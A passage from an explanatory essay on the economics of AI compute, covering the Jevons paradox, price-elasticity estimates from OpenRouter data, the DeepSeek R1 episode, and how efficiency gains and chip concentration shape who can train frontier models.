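Finally, A isn't really constant. Demand also grows because AI improves, more people learn to use it and the economy expands. The model in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes that a 1 per cent rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 1.6 to 2 per cent, and that price elasticity is only 0.2 to 0.7. On those assumptions, total compute could keep growing for years even if each efficiency gain, on its own, reduced it.

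### Longer reasoning and more elaborate agents

When most products get cheaper, people buy more of the same thing. Cheaper tokens can also change how an AI system does each task, by letting it reason for longer, check its answer or try several approaches.

Suppose a company uses AI to answer billing questions, and each correct answer is worth $1. One pass through the model gets 60 per cent right. A second pass to check the answer raises this to 75 per cent, a third to 82 and a fourth to 85. At 10 cents a pass, the second is worth buying because it adds 15 cents of value, but the third is not, because it adds only 7. If the price halves to 5 cents, the third becomes worth buying too, though the fourth, which adds 3 cents, does not. The company now makes three passes per question instead of two, but spends 15 cents instead of 20.

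The company also has software faults that an agent could fix in 100 passes each, and each repair is worth $6. At 10 cents a pass, a repair costs $10, so the company doesn't run the agent. At 5 cents a pass, a repair costs $5, so it does. The lower price has made a new category of work profitable, much as Jevons expected with the steam plough.

Suppose the price fell because each pass needs half as much compute. For every 100 questions, the company used to make 200 passes and now makes 300, so the questions alone need a quarter less compute. One software repair adds 100 passes, bringing compute use back to its original level. A second repair raises it to 25 per cent above that level. Whether total use rises depends on how many such jobs become worth running at the lower price.

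Zhang and Zhang (2026) model this process formally in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. In their model, companies that make AI products choose how elaborate their agents should be. More reasoning steps, stored context and tools make an agent more capable, but each addition helps less than the last, while token use grows linearly. Companies stop when the next addition would cost more in tokens than it is worth, so they build more elaborate agents when tokens get cheaper.

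A lower price then increases token use in two ways. Companies sell more of their product, and each unit of it takes more tokens. Zhang and Zhang call the result a "structural Jevons paradox" if the two effects together give an elasticity above 1. The condition is:

sales response + (complexity response × tokens per step of complexity) > 1

Each term in the condition is an elasticity. Suppose a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 0.6 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in complexity raises tokens by 0.9 per cent. The 0.9 figure fits the model's most elaborate agents, which use ten times as many tokens as a single direct prompt. The condition holds if the price cut makes companies increase complexity by more than about 0.44 per cent, because 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.9 is about 1.

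When Zhang and Zhang halved the token price in a simulation, they found a price elasticity of demand of 1.42. Agents' reasoning depth rose by 45 per cent, their memory by 38 per cent and their use of tools by 25 per cent. If that elasticity were constant, halving the price would lead agents to use about 2.7 times as many tokens. Total compute would rise by 34 per cent if each token needed half as much compute. If the price fell only because the provider cut its profit margin, total compute would be about 2.7 times as high.

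The simulation shows what the model's assumptions imply, not how real customers behave. Zhang and Zhang chose how much capability each addition brings and how many tokens it uses, and those choices largely determine the elasticity. All ten companies they looked at upgraded their agents together, which they regard as a sign of robustness, but every company in the simulation follows the same rule.

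They also imposed the 50 per cent price cut from outside. If the stock of chips were fixed, greater demand would raise rents and offset part of the cut. With an elasticity of 1.42, the formula above gives a 23 per cent rise in rent when efficiency doubles, so the compute cost of a token would fall by 39 per cent instead of 50.

Wiesner and colleagues give a broader reason why demand for reasoning models might not level off. These models can keep using more compute to improve their answers, by following longer chains of thought or exploring more possible solutions. They can also generate and grade their own training examples, so they don't run out of useful training data when developers have used up the text on the internet. Wiesner and colleagues expect people to reinvest the savings even if hardware efficiency improves another 10-fold and software efficiency 1,000-fold.

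Together those gains would be 10,000-fold, so total compute use would fall unless demand for AI work also grew at least 10,000-fold. Evidence that a model improves with more compute doesn't show that anyone will pay for so much more AI work. Wiesner and colleagues themselves describe the investment behind better reasoning as exponential, which is a reason to doubt it. If each improvement takes several times as much compute as the last, its extra value must eventually be very large to justify the cost.

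The argument that a saving in compute raises demand for it is more convincing for developers racing to build the best model. A better training method makes a large run more attractive because the developer gets a better model for the same money. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, an essay from early 2025, calls this the performance effect. Distillation has less of this effect, since it mostly makes existing abilities cheaper.

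In Zhang and Zhang's model, competition adds to the pressure because an AI model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals. A developer that spends its savings on a bigger training run can take customers from one that keeps the money. But this doesn't establish how much customers will pay in total, which limits what all the developers together can keep spending.

### Diminishing returns, budgets and human review

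The billing example shows one limit. The third pass adds 7 cents of value and the fourth only 3, so a company that only answers billing questions spends less in total as passes get cheaper. Its demand stays elastic only if it keeps finding new tasks, such as the software repairs.

Budgets are another limit. A company with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of 1, so efficiency gains let it do more work but don't increase its use of compute unless the rent falls. Elasticity can stay above 1 only if total spending keeps rising. Suppose serving efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, as one estimate for open-weight models suggested, with rents steady and an elasticity of 1.42. Spending would then grow by 63 per cent a year and reach 100 times its starting level in nine to ten years.

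This might be possible if AI can do most people's jobs. Epoch AI pointed out that wages and other pay made up about 60 per cent of the US economy, while all computing hardware accounted for about 0.6 per cent. Companies that can replace workers with AI would therefore have about 100 times as much money to spend, and more if the economy grew faster as a result. If AI only assists workers, most of that money stays in wages and the limit comes much sooner. Even if AI replaces workers, an elasticity of 1.42 couldn't last forever.

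Human review can limit demand long before budgets run out. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) uses the example of software that checks other work, such as Jev, a model its makers named after Jevons. If checks become cheap, a company that used to sample a tenth of its transactions might examine all of them. But Hill argues that what matters is the full cost of a usable check, including preparing the evidence and dealing with doubtful cases. If people do that work, cheaper tokens may change very little.

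Suppose an AI system drafts contracts using $1 of compute each, and a lawyer spends $19 worth of time reviewing each draft. Halving the compute cuts the total cost of a contract by 2.5 per cent, from $20 to $19.50. Even if demand for contracts has an elasticity of 2, the number of contracts rises by only about 5 per cent. Each contract takes half as much compute, so total compute falls by 47 per cent.

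The result reverses if cheap compute can replace some of the lawyer's time. Suppose the company spends the saving on extra automatic checks, so it still pays $1 per contract for compute, and the checks cut the cost of the lawyer's review to $9.50. Each contract now costs $10.50, so demand rises about 3.6-fold, and total compute use rises by the same factor.

How far automatic checks can replace people is uncertain. Hill cites a study of nine leading models used as judges, which found that together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A company would probably keep the lawyer for work where errors are expensive.

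### Demand that levels off

Elasticity can also change as a service gets cheaper. Hull and Sattath use a simple demand curve in one of their examples: the quantity people want is 1 + 3 × (1 − price), with both price and quantity starting at 1. Applied to AI work with the rent of chips held steady, the curve gives these results:

| Efficiency | Price of AI work | AI work wanted | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
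| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

Demand is very elastic at first, and a 50 per cent efficiency gain raises total compute by a third. But people don't want more than 4 units of AI work even when it is free. Once efficiency has tripled, compute use is back where it started, and further gains reduce it. Someone could therefore predict either backfire or large savings, depending on whether they measured only the first gain or only the last.

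Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound in home heating to shrink quickly once a house is warmer than about 22°C, because few people want it hotter. Rebound is larger in poor households, which are often still cold. Similarly, a university that can afford only a few runs of a model would probably use most of any saving for more runs.

Ordinary computing followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI noted that the cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Yet American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of the economy in 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even as computing kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that most people who wanted a computer already had one. The same happened with phones, since someone who already carries one has little use for a second.

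AI spending hasn't levelled off. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and more than 20 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Efficiency improved throughout that period, but so did the models, so efficiency didn't necessarily cause the growth.

Some uses of AI could level off while others keep growing. A person can read only so many summaries of their email, and a hospital has only so many scans to analyze. Software agents can run without anyone reading every step, so human attention limits their use less. But there still have to be tasks worth giving them, and someone has to take responsibility for the results.

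## What the evidence says about demand after efficiency gains

An efficiency gain raises total demand for compute only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Published estimates for language models and cloud computing mostly fall between 0.5 and 1.2, on both sides of that threshold. Most of these estimates measure how customers choose between sellers rather than how much AI they want in total.

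### One model, many sellers

The most direct estimate comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used OpenRouter's records for 2025. They studied only open-weight models, because many companies sell the same model at different prices. In late 2025, 14 of these models had at least ten providers each. If one provider cuts its price and sells more tokens, an improvement in the model can't explain the increase, because the model hasn't changed.

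The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one provider's sales of one model on one day. The researchers estimated the elasticity by measuring how the logarithm of tokens sold varied with the logarithm of the price, adjusting for each provider's speed, the delay before an answer starts and the longest prompt it accepts. They then made the comparison stricter in two steps.

| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
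|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on each date, and each provider's usual sales of that model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first figure is too low because it compares different models. Better models tend to cost more and sell more, which hides part of the effect of price. The second compares only providers of the same model, but a cheap provider might also be better in some way the data don't show. The third therefore compares each provider with its own usual sales. It also removes the effect of anything that changes a model's sales at every provider on a given day, such as a popular new app that uses it.

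A standard error of 0.22 gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether the elasticity is above 1. It also covers only one provider, while the Jevons paradox depends on the elasticity for the whole market.

Suppose two providers each sell 100 tokens of the same model, and one cuts its price by 10 per cent. Its sales rise by 11 tokens, 8 from customers who left the other provider and 3 from new use, so its own elasticity is about 1.1. If both had cut their prices by 10 per cent, neither would have taken customers from the other and each would have sold only 3 more tokens, so the market elasticity is about 0.3.

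An efficiency gain that every provider adopts is like the second case. With a provider elasticity of 1.11, the market elasticity would reach 1 only if 90 per cent of the extra tokens were new use. At the top of the range, about 65 per cent would still have to be new. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their estimate as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run, though they call it preliminary.

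### How far to trust the 1.11

Some of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's routing software. Customers can choose a provider themselves or let the platform choose, and the platform takes price into account. A price cut can therefore bring a provider more traffic even if no customer wants more tokens, which is another reason to expect a lower elasticity for the market as a whole.

Other problems could make the estimate of 1.11 too low. If a provider raises its price because demand has jumped, high prices and high sales occur together, and customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. The speed measurements have a related problem. In the strictest comparison, faster service went with slightly lower sales, probably because providers slow down when they are busy.

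An elasticity near 1 is also surprisingly small for sellers of the same model. If they differed only in price, a small cut should attract most of the customers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that speed, reliability and answer quality varied between providers of the same open-weight models, and that quality also changed over time. The strictest comparison controls for a provider's permanent advantages, but not for a drop in quality that coincides with a price cut.

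Customers may also take weeks to notice a new price. If so, the provider elasticity over several months would be higher than 1.11, and the market elasticity could be higher too. The argument against a Jevons paradox is therefore strongest for the days and weeks after a price change.

The OpenRouter sample is also small and unusual. According to Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models. Its customers are mostly developers who have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A bank with a yearly contract probably responds less to a price change than these developers do.

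In 2026 Demirer and colleagues published a new version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, without Peng as an author and with the subtitle *How Firms Buy and Sell AI*. The 2025 abstract included the elasticities and the conclusion that there was limited scope for a Jevons paradox. The new abstract omits both and focuses on supply, prices and the turnover of leading models. The omission isn't a retraction, but it would be unwise to treat the elasticity of 1.11 as an established constant.

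### Other estimates for language models and cloud computing

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) tried to include closed models too, but this was difficult because their prices hardly change. Across 53 models and 27 weeks, price changes within individual models made up only 0.02 per cent of the total price variation. Nearly all the rest was the fixed gap between cheap and expensive models.

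Lisk therefore combined each company's models into three tiers (flagship, balanced and value) and used the average price that customers paid in each tier. That average varies much more, partly because customers switch between models. If they switch to a cheaper model in the same tier, the average falls even though no seller has cut a price. Lisk used statistical corrections for this and found an elasticity of 0.78 for a typical tier.

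The estimate depends on how much demand exists outside OpenRouter, which nobody can observe. Lisk assumed that the potential market was twice OpenRouter's sales. Assuming 1.5 times instead raises the estimated elasticity to 1.10.

These figures again describe customers who switch between products. Lisk's model also implies an elasticity for all the products together:

market elasticity = price coefficient × share of the potential market outside OpenRouter = 0.211 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

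If every price on OpenRouter fell by 1 per cent, total use there would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. It would be a mistake to rely on this estimate, because the share of the potential market outside OpenRouter is an assumption and the model fixes the size of that market each week.

 It does show how far apart the two kinds of elasticity can be in the same data.

Estimates for ordinary cloud computing cover a longer period. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016) found that demand for public clouds was modestly elastic, while sales and rentals of whole servers barely responded to price. Hull and Sattath give the cloud elasticity as 1.2, for Amazon's EC2 service in 2013. Of two later studies they cite, Jin, Peng and Wang (2026) estimated elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, with only one category of large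 customers slightly above 1. The other, by Brand and colleagues (2025), found an elasticity of about 0.5 where customers could choose between interruptible and on-demand machines.

| Study | What customers were buying | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Amazon cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Jin, Peng and Wang | Groups of virtual machines | 0.63–0.94 |
| Brand and colleagues | Interruptible or on-demand cloud machines | About 0.5 |
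| Demirer and colleagues | An open-weight model from one provider, 2025 | 1.11 |
| Lisk | One company's tier of models, 2025–26 | 0.78 or 1.10 |

The fall from 1.2 to below 1 might mean that cloud demand became less elastic as the market matured. In 2013 many companies were still deciding whether to use a cloud, so a lower price could bring in new customers. But the studies use different methods and cover different products, so the trend could be a coincidence. If it is real, demand for AI in 2026 may respond to price more as cloud demand did in 2013 than as it does today.

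The table leaves out the 1.42 from Zhang and Zhang because it comes from a simulation.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Many people saw the release of R1 in January 2025 as a test of the paradox. R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to OpenAI's best model at a much lower price. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little compute.

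Much of the alarm was over a training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier for V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

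Final training runs accounted for 10 to 23 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true of DeepSeek, its research compute for V3 cost between $24 million and $56 million. That was still cheap, but people who compared the $5.6 million cost of V3's final run with a rival's entire budget greatly overstated the efficiency gain.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox and predicted that use of AI would soar. The prediction that chip purchases would soon fall was wrong, and spending rose instead. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a 2025 capital budget of $75 billion in early February and had raised it to $91–93 billion by October.

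That doesn't show that DeepSeek's efficiency caused the increase. Three days before Nvidia's shares fell, Meta had already announced spending of $60–65 billion for 2025, and data centres take years to plan. Companies also had reasons to spend more that were unrelated to R1, such as the growth of coding agents.

Rental prices are a better test than budgets because they respond within days, but the evidence from them is mixed. SemiAnalysis reported at the end of January 2025 that Amazon's H100 prices had risen in many regions since DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came out, as would be expected if demand is elastic and the stock of chips is fixed. In June, however, Amazon cut its on-demand price for H100 servers by 44 per cent. New chips were arriving throughout this period, so the cut doesn't disprove a rise in demand. The sustained rise in rental prices began only towards the end of 2025, too late to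 attribute to one model released in January.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the immediate effect of DeepSeek's release as an "explosion of demand" for work such as bulk document processing, translation and continuous code generation. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's cheap models there. Programming was a small part, though it grew towards the end of the summer.

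Much of DeepSeek's growth there may also have come at the expense of other models. Its share of tokens peaked at about 20 per cent in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of open-weight models as a whole rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December as customers took up new closed models from xAI. Chip demand depends on total use, which doesn't necessarily rise when one model gains share.

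Besides lowering the price, R1 was the first open-weight model to reason at that level, it showed users its reasoning, and anyone could try it free in an app. Some people who started using it in January would have done so at twice the price.

### Separating cheaper AI from better AI

The same problem affects every chart that shows prices falling and use rising. If the price of a token falls to a third in a year while use rises tenfold, attributing all of the growth to price gives an elasticity of about 2.1. That is well above 1, the level beyond which efficiency gains increase total compute use (the Jevons paradox). But use would have grown anyway, because models improved, agents appeared and more people learned to use them, and the estimate depends on how much growth those changes caused.

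| Growth in use without the price cut | Growth left for price to explain | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.1 |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | None | 0 |

The first two columns multiply to ten in every row, so the totals fit all four elasticities equally well.

On OpenRouter, weekly use of the models in Lisk's sample tripled between late August 2025 and late February 2026, from 3.2 trillion tokens to 9.9 trillion. Posted prices for individual models barely changed, so price cuts on existing models can explain very little of the growth. New models could explain more of it, since the number of models in use rose from 31 to 51 and some of the new ones were cheaper than those they replaced.

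Evidence from two model launches suggests that a lower price brought in new work, while a better model mostly moved existing work. Claude 4 Sonnet was better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost the same. Demirer and colleagues found that in the weeks after its launch, Claude 3.7 lost about as much use as Claude 4 gained. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, and its use seemed to add to the total.

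These are case studies that follow use for only about 20 days after each launch. A better model may lead a company to build a new product, which takes longer than that. Total use on OpenRouter also showed no unusual jump around most major launches. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's cheap coding model.

Evidence from a very different setting, online reviews, points the other way. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI-written reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies, around ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI cut prices, released models or did both. Some Trustpilot reviews are verified, meaning the site has linked them to a real purchase, which makes them harder to fake. If AI makes fake reviews easier to write, unverified reviews, but not verified ones, should change after each date.

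Lerman and colleagues compared about 2.8 million reviews from the week before and the week after each date. Ratings in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point. New models accounted for the change, while price cuts had no clear effect. They think some companies were using AI to attack competitors.

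This is the right kind of comparison because it separates price cuts on existing models from new releases. But reviews are a poor place to look for a price effect. The average review has 33 words, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could write in 2023 for less than a hundredth of a cent, so halving the price would save a company posting fake reviews almost nothing. The saving would be much larger for an agent that uses millions of tokens on one task.

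### Evidence that would settle more

The cleanest evidence would come from a provider that charged randomly chosen customers different prices for the same model. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) argues that past sales records are usually not enough, because sellers considered what customers would pay when they set prices. It proposes varying prices at random within a safe range, separately for different kinds of customer and times of day.

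Even a randomized trial can mislead during a shortage. If a customer reaches a usage limit, the recorded usage is what the provider allowed, and the customer may have wanted more. If a request fails because the system is overloaded, counting it as a refusal to pay makes demand look too low. Both problems were common in 2026, so that year's token counts could easily make customers seem unresponsive to price when they couldn't get more.

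A large, sudden price cut on an unchanged model provides the next best evidence. OpenAI's 80 per cent cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026 is a promising case. With an elasticity of 1, use of Luna would have risen fivefold. Even a fourfold rise would mean an elasticity of only 0.86. Researchers would also need to follow the same customers across all the models they use and subtract the tokens that moved to Luna from other models.

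A study of how efficiency gains affect demand would have to measure compute as well as tokens. When prices fall, many companies buy a better model and keep their bill the same. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German blog post, cites a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article that compares this to personal computers and smartphones, where buyers mostly used falling costs to get better machines. Suppose an efficiency gain halves the compute needed per token, and a company responds by moving to a model that needs twice as much. It uses the same number of tokens, so its demand for tokens looks completely inelastic. But its use of compute hasn't fallen, just as if its demand had an elasticity of 1.

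Token-based estimates may therefore understate the rebound in compute. The size of the error depends on how much more compute, if any, the better models need, and closed developers don't publish that.

### Weeks, years and kinds of use

Over a few weeks, the market elasticity of demand for AI is probably below 1. Estimates for single sellers cluster around 1, and the market figure must be lower unless almost no customers switch between sellers. Companies also don't redesign their products within weeks of a 10 per cent fall in token prices.

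Demand could respond more strongly over several years. If companies make only two-fifths of their eventual adjustment in the period a study covers, a measured elasticity of 0.4 implies a long-run elasticity of 1. Demirer and colleagues allow for this possibility and note that use has grown enormously as prices fell from year to year.

History suggests the adjustment can be slow. According to the journal article, as quoted in another post, *KI ist anders*, steam power and electricity took 40 years or more to spread through the economy, and computers took about 25. Factories with electric motors took a generation to rearrange their floors. Customers can get access to AI much faster because it needs no new grid or cables at their end. But a hospital that adopts a diagnostic tool still has to change its procedures, retrain staff, get regulatory approval and decide who is liable for mistakes.

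Slow adoption also limits how much cheaper tokens can raise demand. In *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, the research group MIT FutureTech reported from a workshop of economists that large fixed costs drive companies' decisions to automate. If a hospital needs $1 million to install a system and would spend $20,000 a year on tokens, halving the token price won't change its decision. Any later growth in its token use would come from finishing the installation, but would appear on a chart to result from the lower price.

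*State of AI* found that demand was inelastic overall, but that price sensitivity varied by type of use. Businesses were willing to pay high prices for valuable work, while demand from hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines was more sensitive to price. Programming and roleplay had very high use at prices at or below the median of $0.73 per million tokens. Finance, health, academia and marketing had higher prices and less use.

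That pattern resembles a demand curve, but it compares different activities. People ask for help with a novel or a game more often than with a tax return, regardless of cost. The study states that it did not analyse cause and effect.

A free offer comes closer to showing how price affects demand. For most of 2025, programming made up more than 80 per cent of the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter. In late November, when some consumer apps began to offer one of the models free, its use for roleplay, academic questions and general technology questions grew quickly. *State of AI* attributes the change to an influx of people who weren't developers. Free access evidently attracts people whom a low price doesn't, though many may leave when the offer ends.

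Among the large uses of AI compute, coding agents are the most likely to have elastic demand. They use many tokens, so their owners care about the price, and a lower price makes more jobs worth giving to agents. Demand for generating training data and running automated experiments is probably elastic too. Nobody has measured the elasticity of any of these uses separately.

Translation looks different because demand is limited by the amount of text to translate. Customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.17 per million prompt tokens for translation in late 2025, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation, and mostly chose less capable models. They will switch models for a small saving, but a company with a fixed number of manuals won't need more translation when the price falls. Demand for reading medical scans is similarly limited by the number of patients.

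## How scarcity and efficiency affect who can build frontier models

When a better method halves the compute needed to train a model, a developer with a small budget can build a model it couldn't afford before, and a developer with a huge budget can build a more capable model than anyone has yet built. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first gain the access effect and the second the performance effect.

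In one hypothetical scenario, there are three kinds of developer: companies that spend heavily to build the most capable models, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups. At first, nobody can train a model with a certain new ability, such as finding security flaws in software. As efficiency improves, the biggest spenders train one first, then the companies with moderate budgets, and eventually an individual can too. By then, the biggest spenders have models with further abilities that nobody else can match.

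The early history of language models fits this pattern. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell about 3.2-fold each year. But the best models became more expensive to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million, about 20 times as much as GPT-3.

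Leading developers keep their advantage only where a better model is worth more. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds little accuracy and small developers can catch up. In share trading or a court case, by contrast, the side with a slightly better model may win nearly everything. Large companies can also keep customers after losing their technical lead, for example by building a chatbot into software that people already use.

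### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose a developer has one hundredth of the leader's compute and its budget never grows. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the developer's compute does g^t times as much after t years. It reaches the leader's present level when g^t equals 100, so:

t = ln 100 ÷ ln g

| Efficiency gain per year | Starting with 1/100 of the leader's compute | Starting with 1/10 |
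|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1 year |

These rates cover most of the range of estimates for training. Controlled experiments with small models found about 1.6-fold, the standard estimate for pretraining is close to threefold, and Epoch AI's best guess for all training was tenfold.

By the time the developer reaches that level, the leader will have advanced too. The leader uses the better methods as well and also gets 100 times as much from its compute, so the gap would still be a hundredfold even if its budget stayed the same. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the leader would use about 850 times as much compute after 4.2 years, and the gap would be 85,000-fold. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the developer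 would need only two years, but the gap would still grow to 2,500-fold.

Fivefold annual growth probably can't last that long. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018, in which the number of chips per cluster grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and chip speed 1.4-fold. Runs can't keep getting longer, which Epoch AI expects could slow the growth of training compute after 2027. But even if the leader's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would be 47 times as large after 4.2 years.

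A developer with less compute than the leader stays much closer to the frontier if its compute grows as fast as the leader's. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer with one hundredth of the leader's compute, growing at the same rate, stays ln 100 ÷ ln 15, or 1.7, years behind. If its compute stops growing and only its efficiency improves, it falls further behind every year and takes 4.2 years to reach the leader's starting level.

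Rising rents also delay small developers. The rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60 per cent in the year to October 2026. For a developer on a fixed budget, that cancels about five months of progress when efficiency triples every year. A company that had already signed a multi-year contract wouldn't face the higher rent until the contract ran out.

### Secret methods, scale and distillation

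The calculation assumes that every developer benefits equally from each improvement, but leading developers keep many of their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their own teams less than they cost outside customers.

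Some improvements, such as the switch to the Transformer, save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If new methods made large runs three times as efficient each year but small runs only 1.6 times as efficient, a developer with one hundredth of the leader's compute would need 9.8 years to reach the leader's present level. It would need 4.2 years if small runs also became three times as efficient each year.

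Secrets leak because researchers change jobs and a rival's success shows that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as high.

But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Large developers also copy small ones, which is especially easy when the small ones publish their models. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so learning from others evidently hasn't spared them most of the compute that research requires.

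Distillation helps followers more. In this context it means training a model on answers written by a rival's better model. Epoch AI weakly estimates that it can save several times the compute, but probably not ten times. It also works better for some skills than for others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into existing models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the larger versions did nearly as well as R1 at mathematics, but the smallest lost more than half of R1's score in science:

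| Model | Parameters used per token | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling a model doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Leading developers can limit distillation by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers, though they lose some sales.

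### What a frontier run costs and who has the chips

The largest training run with a public estimate produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies have disclosed little since early 2025, so there may well have been larger ones. Epoch AI uses a simple formula to convert operations into money:

cost = operations ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming each chip reached 40 per cent of that speed, training Grok 4 would have taken about 350 million H100-hours. At $2.74 an hour, the price of completed rentals in mid-October 2026, those hours would cost $960 million. xAI trained Grok 4 largely on its own chips and probably paid less. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.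 Poleg's estimates, which also come from Epoch AI's data, count only the part of the chips' purchase price that a run uses up.

The final training run also accounted for only a tenth to a quarter of research spending on compute at the companies with published estimates, so a $960 million run would imply a research compute budget of $4 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the compute needed to serve customers.

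Very few developers have access to compute on this scale. Epoch AI estimates how much the five largest could use at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
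| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

OpenAI alone had roughly 350 times the early capacity of NAIRR, the American scheme for public researchers.

Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Google alone had about 25 per cent and Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

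The leading company with the most chips doesn't always have the best model. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet in November 2026 the two companies' newest models held the top two places on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Good research can evidently make up for a gap of that size, but not necessarily for a hundredfold one.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not be able to keep expanding their compute at the current rate for much longer. They probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Other developers would then stop falling further behind in raw compute, but they would share only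 the remaining fifth.

### Why small clusters don't open the frontier

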